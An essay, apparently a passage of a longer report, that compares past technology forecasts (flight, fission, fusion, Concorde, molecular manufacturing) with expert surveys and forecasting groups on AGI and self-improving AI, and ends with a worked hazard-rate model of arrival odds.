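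Wilbur was pessimistic because the season had gone badly and he didn't yet know why. The cause was an error in the standard figures for calculating lift. That winter the brothers measured small wings in a wind tunnel, and by the autumn of 1902 they had a glider that flew well. Wilbur had taken the results of a correctable error as evidence that powered flight was a long way off.

Wright told his audience in 1908 that the experience had put him off prediction for good, but in a letter that January, *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, Wright (1908) stood by his forecast that anyone else would need at least five years to solve the problem of flight independently. He also mocked French rivals who had promised two years earlier to surpass the Wrights within three months. Twelve days after the letter, Henri Farman flew a one-kilometre circuit near Paris, and in July 1909 Louis Blériot flew across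 the English Channel. The French forecast was far too optimistic. Wright's was probably too pessimistic, though French designers had borrowed enough from him that it is debatable whether they solved the problem independently.

The best-known newspaper forecast is a New York Times editorial of 9 October 1903, which suggested that mathematicians and mechanics might produce a working flying machine in one million to ten million years. The Wrights flew theirs 69 days later. But the editorial was ridiculing Samuel Langley, whose machine had fallen into the Potomac River two days earlier, and it gave no technical basis for its figure. Better-informed journalists disagreed. *The Failure of Langley's Aerodrome*, which Scientific American published on 17 October, treats the crash as one step towards solving the problem and quotes Langley blaming the launching mechanism.

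The astronomer Simon Newcomb is a better example of expert error. Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quotes his claim to have shown that no combination of known substances, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air. He and Rutherford both limited their claims to what was known. Rutherford was right, because atomic power needed a discovery that nobody had made, but Newcomb was wrong, because the Wrights flew with wood, cloth and a petrol engine. They needed better engineering, but anyone could buy the materials.

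The Wrights didn't foresee what aircraft would be for, either. *Another Hope Fading*, an article in a Utah newspaper, reports that they thought flying machines wouldn't revolutionise transport and would be most valuable in war and for reaching inaccessible places.

### Technologies that came late or not at all

Fusion releases energy by joining light nuclei, as the Sun does. In 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, chairing a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted that scientists would learn to control it within two decades. In January 1958 British researchers announced that their ZETA machine had probably achieved fusion in a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. They withdrew the claim within months. Plasma turned out to leak heat and escape from magnetic fields much more easily than early theory suggested.

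Money was a second obstacle. In 1980 the United States Congress passed a law that aimed for a demonstration plant by the end of the century, but never provided the funding. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of energy from fuel that its lasers had hit with 2.05 megajoules, but the lasers drew roughly 300 megajoules from the grid. ITER, the large international reactor in southern France, is due to start research in 2034 under a schedule announced in 2024. Several private companies promise to be faster, but as of 2026 no fusion plant supplies electricity to customers.

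Supersonic passenger travel was known to be physically possible, but cost, demand and politics held it back. In the 1960s American officials expected airlines to need about 500 supersonic airliners by 1990. Congress cut off funding for the American design in 1971, and the United States banned civil supersonic flights over land in 1973 because of the noise. Only 14 Concordes, built by Britain and France, entered airline service. From 1976 until 2003 they crossed the Atlantic in about three and a half hours, but they used so much fuel per passenger that few people could afford to fly on them. In 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to lift the American ban, though no airline has a supersonic aircraft yet.

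Two weeks after the first Moon landing in 1969, the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun presented a plan for two ships to leave for Mars in November 1981. President Nixon didn't adopt it. Astronauts last landed on the Moon in December 1972, and nobody has travelled far beyond it. A Mars crew would face technical problems such as radiation and keeping life support working for years, but the first obstacle was political. The Moon programme had been a race against the Soviet Union, and once America had won, Congress saw little reason to pay for a longer and more expensive trip.

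In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines called assemblers would build products, and copies of themselves, by putting molecules in place one at a time. He argued that no physical law forbids such devices, since living cells already contain molecular machines, and he expected the technology within decades. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that an assembler's mechanical "fingers" would be too fat to work among atoms and would stick to the atoms they picked up. Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, but few people have been paid to try, so we still don't know whether the main obstacle is chemistry or lack of effort.

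| Technology | What was known to be possible | What experts said | What happened | Main cause of the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fission | Nuclei hold large stores of energy, but nobody knew how to release it | Rutherford, 1933: moonshine, with present knowledge; Fermi, 1939: 10% | Chain reaction in December 1942 | An unforeseen discovery, then huge wartime spending |
| Powered flight | Birds and gliders fly | Wilbur Wright, 1901: not in our lifetime; Newcomb, 1903: not with known means | First flights in December 1903 | Wrong data on lift; mistaking hard engineering for impossibility |
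| Fusion power | The Sun and, from 1952, hydrogen bombs | Bhabha, 1955: control within two decades | No commercial electricity by 2026 | Physics harder than expected, then cost |
| Supersonic passenger travel | Military aircraft had done it since 1947 | American officials, 1960s: about 500 airliners by 1990 | 14 Concordes in airline service, until 2003 | Cost, demand and noise |
| Crewed travel beyond the Moon | Rockets had taken people to the Moon | Von Braun, 1969: leave for Mars in 1981 | Nobody has gone | Politics and cost |
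| Molecular manufacturing | Cells build molecules with molecular machines | Drexler, 1986: within decades; Smalley: impossible as described | No general-purpose assembler | Unsettled: chemistry, lack of effort or both |

### Why a list of cases proves little

Two of the six technologies in the table arrived sooner than experts expected, and the other four arrived late, lasted only briefly or haven't arrived. That proportion doesn't show how accurate experts usually are, because the table includes these cases for their fame. Suppose experts had made forecasts about 1,000 technologies and got 900 roughly right, with 50 arriving early and 50 late. An optimist could list ten striking early arrivals and a skeptic ten disappointments, and both lists would be accurate. They could make similar lists if the experts had been right only 100 times.

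Individual predictions go through the same filter. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free* put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933 and a war fought with atomic bombs in 1956. The real discovery came in January 1934, within weeks of the year he gave. But Wells also wrote about time travel, invisibility and an invasion from Mars, and people don't usually count those stories as failed predictions.

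Choosing a reasonable reference class doesn't solve the problem either, because there is more than one and the choice largely decides the forecast. Following Chalmers's evolution argument, we could compare AI with other things that nature had already achieved. Birds, the Sun and living cells showed that flight, fusion and molecular machinery were possible. Flight came two years after Wilbur Wright despaired of it, but fusion power and molecular assemblers still don't exist. We could also compare AI with inventions that governments raced to build, such as the atomic bomb and the Moon landing, which would make quick success look normal.

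### A more systematic search

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) tried to get beyond anecdotes by measuring sudden jumps in 38 trends across 21 areas, from the height of buildings to the ratings of chess programs. The team measured each jump by how many years it put the technology ahead of its previous trend. If a technology had been improving by two units a year and then gained 200 units in five years, it made 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years.

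The team counted a jump as large if it was worth at least 100 years of progress and as robust if it clearly broke with the earlier trend. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump, and ten events accounted for all of these jumps. On average, such jumps made up 14% of a trend's total progress. The team had chosen trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so they regard these rates as a loose upper limit for technology in general.

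Nuclear weapons were among the ten events. According to *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020), explosives had taken about a thousand years to go from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, a jump equal to some 7,000 years of progress at the earlier rate. The paper found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar.

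Flight shows how gradual progress can cause a sudden change. The Wrights' 1903 aircraft flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the speed of the fastest ocean liners. If it could have crossed the Atlantic, its speed would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. But no aircraft could cross nonstop until 1919, and by then aircraft were about four times as fast as the liners. Anyone tracking the speed and range of aircraft could have anticipated the jump in crossing speed. AI could follow the same pattern if its abilities improved steadily but had little effect on the speed of research until it could do every part of the work.

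The researchers also found an expert error less famous than Rutherford's. Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, and physicists thought theory ruled them out at temperatures above about 30 kelvin. In 1987 scientists found one that worked above 90 kelvin. Another of the ten events, the steamship Great Eastern, resembles Concorde. Launched in 1858, it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never found enough cargo to fill it, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about forty years.

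Neither of the two AI trends had a jump of more than ten years. The ratings of the best chess programs rose smoothly from 1984 to 2018. AlexNet, a 2012 image recognition program that many people remember as a breakthrough, was only a few years ahead of its trend, though the researchers had just two years of earlier data. Two trends are too few to show that AI always improves smoothly. Of all 38 trends, 15 had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and in 14 of those, at least one sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace suggests that a jump may be a sign of more fast progress to come, but she calls this a quick observation that needs checking.

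The study shows that large jumps happen but are uncommon, even in areas that seemed likely to have them. But it measures progress only on things people had managed to do, so it can't show how often a technology like fusion power fails to arrive. It also compares progress with past trends rather than with what experts said, and insiders may have expected a jump that broke the trend.

### Would anyone notice in time?

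Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cited Fermi and the Wrights to argue that there will be no clear warning before AGI. His essay begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. The smoke was reported by 75% of students who were alone, compared with 10% of those who were with two actors who ignored it.

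Isegoria's *What's a fire alarm for?* quotes Yudkowsky's point that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door. According to Yudkowsky, people still leave when an alarm sounds because everyone has heard it, so they won't look foolish for going.

Eliezer Yudkowsky thought there would be no clear signal that AGI was close. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) argues that important technologies often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to the scientists developing them. If so, expert doubt is poor evidence that there is plenty of time. If experts say "decades away" 80% of the time when success is five years off and 95% of the time when it is fifty years off, hearing them say it should raise the odds of the longer wait by a factor of only about 1.2. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes his conclusion that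 people who wait for a signal will not act "until it's too late to help much, in the best case".

A reader on the discussion site MetaFilter replied that AI has had the opposite problem, because it had supposedly been ten years away for longer than the reader had been alive. Fusion supports the same objection. Yudkowsky's examples show that experts can be too pessimistic just before a success. But his argument depends on how often they are, and the examples can't show that because they all come from technologies that succeeded. At most, he gives a reason to prepare early under uncertainty, without showing that AGI is close.

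The AI researcher Oren Etzioni replied differently. He expected "canaries", early achievements that would warn people of AGI as a canary's collapse once warned miners of gas. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that canaries help only if they come well before AGI. People also have to agree beforehand on what counts as one. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists chess, Go, the Turing test, art and driving as achievements that people once proposed as signs of imminent AGI. AI systems have since managed them, but most people did not conclude that AGI was imminent. People may have ignored the warnings, or these may have been bad tests, since a program can play excellent chess and do nothing else.

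The history of fission partly supports Etzioni. Physicists could measure k, the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. A chain reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's first large test assembly, in 1941, reached about 0.87, and the one that succeeded in 1942 reached 1.0006. Insiders could see that they were getting closer, but the work was secret by then, so the public could not use k as a canary.

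Flight supports Yudkowsky more. According to *They Wouldn't Believe*, many of the Wrights' acquaintances avoided mentioning the first reported flights to the brothers because they were embarrassed to discuss anything so preposterous. For those people, even success didn't serve as an alarm. Embarrassment explains inaction on AI less well in 2026, when Amodei has publicly called for a slower pace and two governments have agreed to talk about it. But there is still no agreed result that would make them all stop.

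### How AI compares with the earlier cases

The biggest difference is that AI generates revenue to fund its own development as it improves. A chain reaction is useless until k reaches 1, and a fusion plant can't sell electricity until it produces more than it uses. Fission work depended throughout the war, and fusion work for decades, on governments or investors willing to fund a distant goal. AI companies already earn billions of dollars a year from systems that can't do all of AI research, so a failure to reach self-improvement on schedule needn't end the work. AI development is therefore less likely to end as the Mars programme did.

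But revenue doesn't guarantee progress towards any particular goal. Airlines have earned money throughout the last fifty years, yet ordinary airliners are no faster than they were in the 1960s. Passengers cared more about low fares than speed, so manufacturers worked on making flights cheaper. AI companies could likewise find that customers want cheaper and more reliable assistants rather than automated scientists. But the companies themselves want automated research because it would help them beat their rivals, so weak demand is less likely to stop self-improving AI than it was to stop Concorde.

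Self-improving AI could still be delayed as fusion was, because the problem may be harder than it looks. Nobody can name a missing discovery as clearly as Szilard could in 1933, or show that none is needed. The nearest equivalent of k is r, the returns to research. Fermi could measure k by stacking uranium and graphite and counting neutrons, but estimates of r are still too rough to show whether it is above or below 1.

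## How have predictions about AI itself fared?

In 1955 four American researchers asked for money to hold a summer workshop at Dartmouth College on how machines could use language, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. They thought ten people could make a significant advance on at least one of these goals in two months. The workshop gave the field of artificial intelligence its name, but the work took much longer than two months.

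Later predictions that gave a date were also too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the field's pioneers, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but no computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, and in 1985 they were still far from it. Good's forecast for the end of the century also failed, though unlike Simon he had called it only "more probable than not".

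When Vinge made his forecast in 1993, he knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years, as the writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him. He gave his forecast a fixed window, 2005 to 2030, so that the date couldn't keep moving later. That window is still open. Kurzweil's main dates haven't passed either. He has long predicted human-level AI by 2029, and Fisher and Severini give the mid-2040s as his date for the Singularity.

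### Is AI always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The most common forecast was 15 to 25 years from the date of the prediction. They reported that experts contradicted one another, and that the experts' predictions were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had failed.

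The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced it to how Armstrong and Sotala had built and read a spreadsheet, and they agreed with her. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* adds that the study's public dataset doesn't divide people into experts and non-experts. The study is therefore no evidence that AI researchers know as little as non-experts about when strong AI will arrive, though it doesn't show that they know more.

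The correction doesn't affect the cluster at 15 to 25 years. A prediction made in 2010 for 2030 would fall in that cluster and might still come true, so the cluster alone doesn't show that the field keeps postponing the same promise. People who publish dates are also an unusual group. AI Impacts thinks that optimists are more likely to become AI experts, and that optimistic predictions are more likely to get published.

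A survey from the 1970s supports this explanation. The AI researcher Donald Michie asked computer scientists when they expected human-level AI, and their answers suggest that most thought, correctly, that it wouldn't arrive by 2014. About ten times as many people answered his survey as made the handful of well-known public predictions from before 1980, yet Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted it as a single prediction. Simon's twenty-year forecast was probably never the typical view, even among his colleagues.

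In a later chapter, Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh examined five famous claims about AI, including the Dartmouth proposal and Kurzweil's 1999 predictions. They concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that explicit models do better than expert judgment.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys collect predictions from people who would never have published one. Thorstad reports that in a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median respondent among highly cited AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070.

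The longest survey series comes from AI Impacts, whose *FAQ* says that the same researcher led it in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its central question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which the *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents ignore any advantage that comes from being human, as with jury service. They judge what will be feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, and assume that science continues undisrupted. We can therefore learn little from their dates about the two exceptions that matter most to the popular claim, a catastrophe and a decision to refuse the technology.

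AI Impacts also asks when machines will be able to do every occupation. For each survey, the table gives the year in which the combined forecast reached a 50% chance:

| Survey | All tasks | All occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. The date forecast for all occupations should therefore be no later than the date for all tasks, but in every survey it is decades later. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article about the latest survey, reports that the researchers don't know why the gap is so large, though differences in definition and wording may contribute. People asked about "tasks" may picture short exercises, while people asked about occupations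 may picture a surgeon's whole working week. The choice of question moves the date by 56 years, whereas developments in AI between 2016 and 2024 moved the date for tasks by only 19 years, from 2061 to 2042.

In 2016 the respondents expected to wait 45 years for machines that could do every task, and by the end of 2024 they expected to wait 18. If the predicted date had kept receding, as it did for fusion, the wait would have stayed at 45 years. If the date had stayed the same, the wait would have fallen by eight years, but it fell by 27. Researchers have moved the date closer in every survey since the first, which suggests they were slow to recognise how fast the field was moving. The latest date could still be an overreaction to a few years of rapid progress.

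The shift from 2047 to 2042 reflects opinions from December 2024, before most of the recent progress in automating AI research, although AI Impacts published the results in September 2026. Portfolio reports that the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues and got 2,052 responses (about 10%). The team analysed 1,580 of these after removing people invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at such venues.

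The same surveys include narrower milestones, some of which people can already check. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which reports the 2023 survey, gives at least a 50% chance that AI could build a payment-processing website by 2028. According to VentureBeat, respondents expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems good enough for top mathematics journals, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the Millennium Prize problems. If their computer-checkable proof stands, they solved the problem about three years after the survey rather than 27. Alpoge shares the credit, so the result may not show what AI can do alone.

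Few surveys have covered self-improvement directly. Thorstad notes that in the 2016 survey the median respondent gave only a 10% chance that superintelligence would follow within two years of human-level AI. In October 2026 Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that help to create better versions of themselves, which can then continue the process with little human intervention. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 26.2% thought this ability already existed, 21.4% expected it within two years, and only 2.9% said it would never come. The sample is too small to be strong evidence, but the share who thought the ability already existed suggests that respondents disagreed about what counts as self-improvement, as well as about the future.

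### The persuasion tournament

Surveys give respondents little reason to think hard or to be accurate. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock co-founded, tried to encourage both in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent four months on questions about AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers. They had incentives to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. They made their final changes by 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

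By the time the institute published its first scores, 38 of the 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened in AI:

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
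| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Better language models help with all four of these results, so the superforecasters' misses are better described as one large mistake about the speed of progress. If the results had been unrelated, their forecasts would have implied a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen.

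They weren't pessimistic about technology in general. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air. The experts and superforecasters were almost equally accurate across all the short-term questions. Taking the median forecast of a whole group improved accuracy a lot, but still didn't beat a simple algorithm that extended the current trend.

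The institute hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but participants who had done well on the first 38 questions were no more or less worried about the dangers of the coming century than those who had done badly. Correctly predicting MATH scores three years ahead therefore gives little extra reason to trust someone's predictions about 2100.

### A panel that gives AGI an 80% chance

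The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked them about AGI, using a demanding definition. A commercially available system would have to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. Running it would have to cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

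The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

People often quote the year without the condition. Multiplying the experts' two answers gives a rough overall forecast:

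- by 2039: 0.8 × 25% = 20%
- by 2050: 0.8 × 50% = 40%
- by 2065: 0.8 × 75% = 60%

The overall chance of AGI doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s, and a fifth of the probability lies outside the forecast, which is far from inevitability. That fifth includes the chance that AGI is impossible, but also a global catastrophe, a lasting ban, a system that costs too much to run, a panel that can't agree, and AGI arriving after the forecast period, such as in 2110. Self-improving AI could also arrive without meeting the definition of AGI, if a system mastered AI research before law or accountancy.

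The same experts gave a combined 35% chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as agriculture did, a threshold close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. Superforecasters gave a slightly lower chance.

The panel may already be repeating the tournament's mistake. Its experts forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos. More than four-fifths of the forecast increase had therefore happened with over seven months of the year left.

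### The fastest forecasts

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, became known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. Unusually, the group grades its own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised the figure to about 75% using data up to July 2026.

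Their forecasts have since shortened again. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) predicted when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In April, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for this from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new data and partly because a new Claude model had impressed him. The model led him to lower his estimate of how long a task an AI must be able to complete to reach this point, from three years of human work to one. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that nobody knows what task length would be enough, or whether any finite length would be.

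In November the group changed its mind much more sharply. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses a higher standard, the "superhuman AI researcher", which a company has when it would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given a 50% chance of reaching this standard before 2029. Now all of them think it will probably be reached in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

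The group changed its forecast mainly because of METR's report on Anthropic, from which it calculates that AI progress has sped up by a factor of about 1.7. Under even its most aggressive model, the chance of that happening by November 2026 had been less than 4%. It makes sense to change a forecast after such a surprise, but the estimate covers only one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times. The group published quickly and warned that its modelling might contain errors. It was also not sure why its earlier model was wrong, which is a reason for caution about the new one.

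Other observers have moved in this direction, though not all as far. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites tentative extrapolations in which AI completes months-long research projects by mid-2028.

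*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports, based on company figures, that by November Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, and that OpenAI's researchers were using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. It concludes that the leading companies are close to handing the execution of research over to AI. That conclusion does not cover choosing what to research, which a superhuman AI researcher would also have to do.

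The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks the fast forecasters are extrapolating from the wrong trend. Test designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and real research has fewer of those. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI completes much shorter tasks than the benchmark trend implies. At OpenAI, the length of real tasks that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* or METR's trend would predict. His evidence includes little from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data, while the November forecast depends mainly on Anthropic, so each side could be right about the companies it has studied.

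Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, falls between these groups. On 26 July 2026, its forecasters' median date was August 2028 for "weakly general" AI and October 2032 for the first general AI system. To count as weakly general, a single system must pass a basic conversation test, a language puzzle test, a school mathematics exam and an old video game. A general AI system must pass a much harder conversation test, score highly on exam questions and coding problems, and be able to assemble a model car.

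| Forecast | When made | What has to happen | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI researchers beat the best human researchers without AI | Probably 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | One system passes four modest tests | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | One system passes harder tests and builds a model car | October 2032 |
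| AI Impacts survey, tasks | December 2024 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute panel | April–May 2026 | AI beats top professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 2050, if before 2100 (80% chance) |
| AI Impacts survey, occupations | December 2024 | Machines can do every occupation | 2098 |

Different definitions explain some of this seventy-year spread, since a system could outdo every AI researcher and still be unable to build a model car. But the fast forecasters and the panel disagree even when their definitions are similar. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of AI that can do all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, while the panel's experts put the chance of something similar by 2039 at only about 20%. No difference in definition accounts for a gap that large, though the panel did answer before METR's report.

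### How forecasts can be both too early and too late

Simon expected general AI far too soon, while the tournament's forecasters expected high test scores far too late. Both errors were possible partly because a test is much narrower than a job. Suppose a research project has 20 steps and an AI system gets each one right 95% of the time. It would score 95% on a test of single steps but complete only 36% of projects without an error (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it would complete 82%. Test scores can therefore rise quickly for years while people still have to supervise most of the work. A small further gain can then make a large practical difference.

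Forecasters also make different mistakes at different times. Simon and Newell expected computer mastery of chess sooner than it happened, and chess is as narrow a target as any modern benchmark, so the kind of target can't fully explain forecasters' errors. In the 1950s, they had a few promising programs but no long record of progress to extend. Forecasters in 2022 had such a record, but most expected the trend to weaken. It held or steepened as companies spent far more on AI than before.

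Who makes the forecast also matters. Enthusiasts volunteered the famous early dates, whereas the tournament recruited participants and asked them all the same questions. Michie also approached his respondents himself, and their predictions of human-level AI weren't too early.

Moving every AGI date earlier to correct for the recent errors would be a mistake. Forecasters underestimated how quickly AI's test results would improve, but nobody yet knows whether they also underestimated how soon general AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project has already erred in both directions, as its 2025 scenario predicted faster progress than occurred and its 2026 model predicted slower progress. One of the tournament's remaining questions, whether Nick Bostrom will say by 2030 that AGI exists, will provide a partial check. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

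## How confident can a long-run forecast be?

Forecasts don't always become less reliable as they extend further into the future. In Bostrom's example, a traveller may be hard to locate after one hour but will almost certainly have reached her destination after five. Similarly, the eventual arrival of self-improving AI could be easier to forecast than its arrival by 2040. But the comparison holds only if nothing ends AI development early and progress doesn't slow too much.

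If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance that it has happened is 63% after one century and 99% after five. Bostrom uses this reasoning to argue that a civilisation probably couldn't collapse and recover for ever, because even a small yearly chance of breaking out of the cycle eventually adds up to near-certainty. He makes an exception for a yearly chance that shrinks towards zero fast enough. If the chance starts at 3% and falls by a twentieth each year, the event has only a 45% chance of ever happening. AI research could follow this pattern if funders and researchers left after each disappointing year.

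### A worked example

Take self-improving AI here to mean AI that does all the research needed to produce its successor. The following numbers are made up, but they show what a confident forecast requires. Let the chance that such AI is feasible (F) be 95%. If it is feasible, three things can happen in any year:

- it arrives, with a chance of 3% (a)
- the world adopts a ban that lasts for ever, with a chance of 0.3% (b)
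- a catastrophe ends the research for good, with a chance of 0.2% (c)

These are hazard rates, meaning the chance that something happens in a given year if it hasn't happened before. Whichever of the three comes first settles the matter, and the chance that arrival comes first is its share of the total rate:

P(it ever arrives) = F × a ÷ (a + b + c) = 0.95 × 3 ÷ 3.5 = 81%

The popular claim makes an exception for catastrophe, so a fair test of it sets c to zero. That gives 0.95 × 3 ÷ 3.3, or 86%. For a deadline t years away, the formula is:

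P(it arrives within t years) = P(it ever arrives) × (1 − e^(−(a + b + c) × t))

Over the 74 years from the end of 2026 to the end of 2100, this comes to 75%. The next table shows the effect of changing one or two inputs at a time.

| Inputs | By 2040 | By 2100 | Ever | Ever, with no risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 32% | 75% | 81% | 86% |
| 80% chance that it is feasible | 27% | 63% | 69% | 73% |
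| 99% chance that it is feasible | 33% | 78% | 85% | 90% |
| Arrival rate of 1% | 12% | 42% | 63% | 73% |
| Arrival rate of 10% | 70% | 90% | 90% | 92% |
| Ban rate of 1% | 30% | 65% | 68% | 71% |
| Ban rate of 0.03% | 32% | 80% | 88% | 94% |
| 99.9% chance that it is feasible, ban rate of 0.01% | 34% | 85% | 93% | 99.6% |

Nobody can consistently be more confident that self-improving AI will arrive than that it is possible. A forecaster who is 99.5% sure that it is possible, and who ignores catastrophes, can be 99% sure that it will arrive only if they put the chance that the world permanently gives up the technology below about 0.015% a year, or about one in 6,600.

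The example also shows when it is easier to forecast whether self-improving AI will ever arrive than whether it will arrive by 2040. If all three rates were ten times lower, the chance of arrival by 2040 would drop from 32% to 4%. If they were ten times higher, it would rise to 81%. The chance that it ever arrives stays at 81% in both cases, because it depends only on the rates relative to one another. A forecaster who has no idea how fast events will move can therefore still estimate the chance that it ever arrives, but only if she knows how likely arrival is compared with a lasting ban. The record of technology forecasts is little help with that.

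### Are constant rates reasonable?

The arrival rate probably won't stay the same for 74 years. It could rise as AI speeds up AI research, or fall if today's methods stop improving. If it were 10% a year for the next ten years, while companies are spending heavily, and 0.5% a year after that, the chance of arrival by 2036 would be 59%, compared with 24% at a constant 3%. But the chance that self-improving AI ever arrives would be 75%, less than the 81% in the original example. Someone who expects it very soon can therefore reasonably be less sure that it will come at all.

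The ban in the example also has to last for ever, which would be hard to achieve. If a ban has a 1% chance of collapsing each year, there is an even chance that it will be gone within 69 years. Bostrom writes that, for a refusal to be permanent, enough people would have to become unwilling to continue, no country or underground group could remain able to carry on, and nobody could overturn the policy for tens of thousands of years. The restraints that countries have placed on nuclear and biological weapons are only about half a century old. But Bostrom also describes how a very stable political system might make such a refusal last, by using much better surveillance to preserve the status quo. A ban rate of 0.3% implies about a 20% chance of a permanent ban by 2100 if nothing else happens first. For readers who find that too high, the table also gives a rate of 0.03%, which makes the popular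 claim 94% likely.

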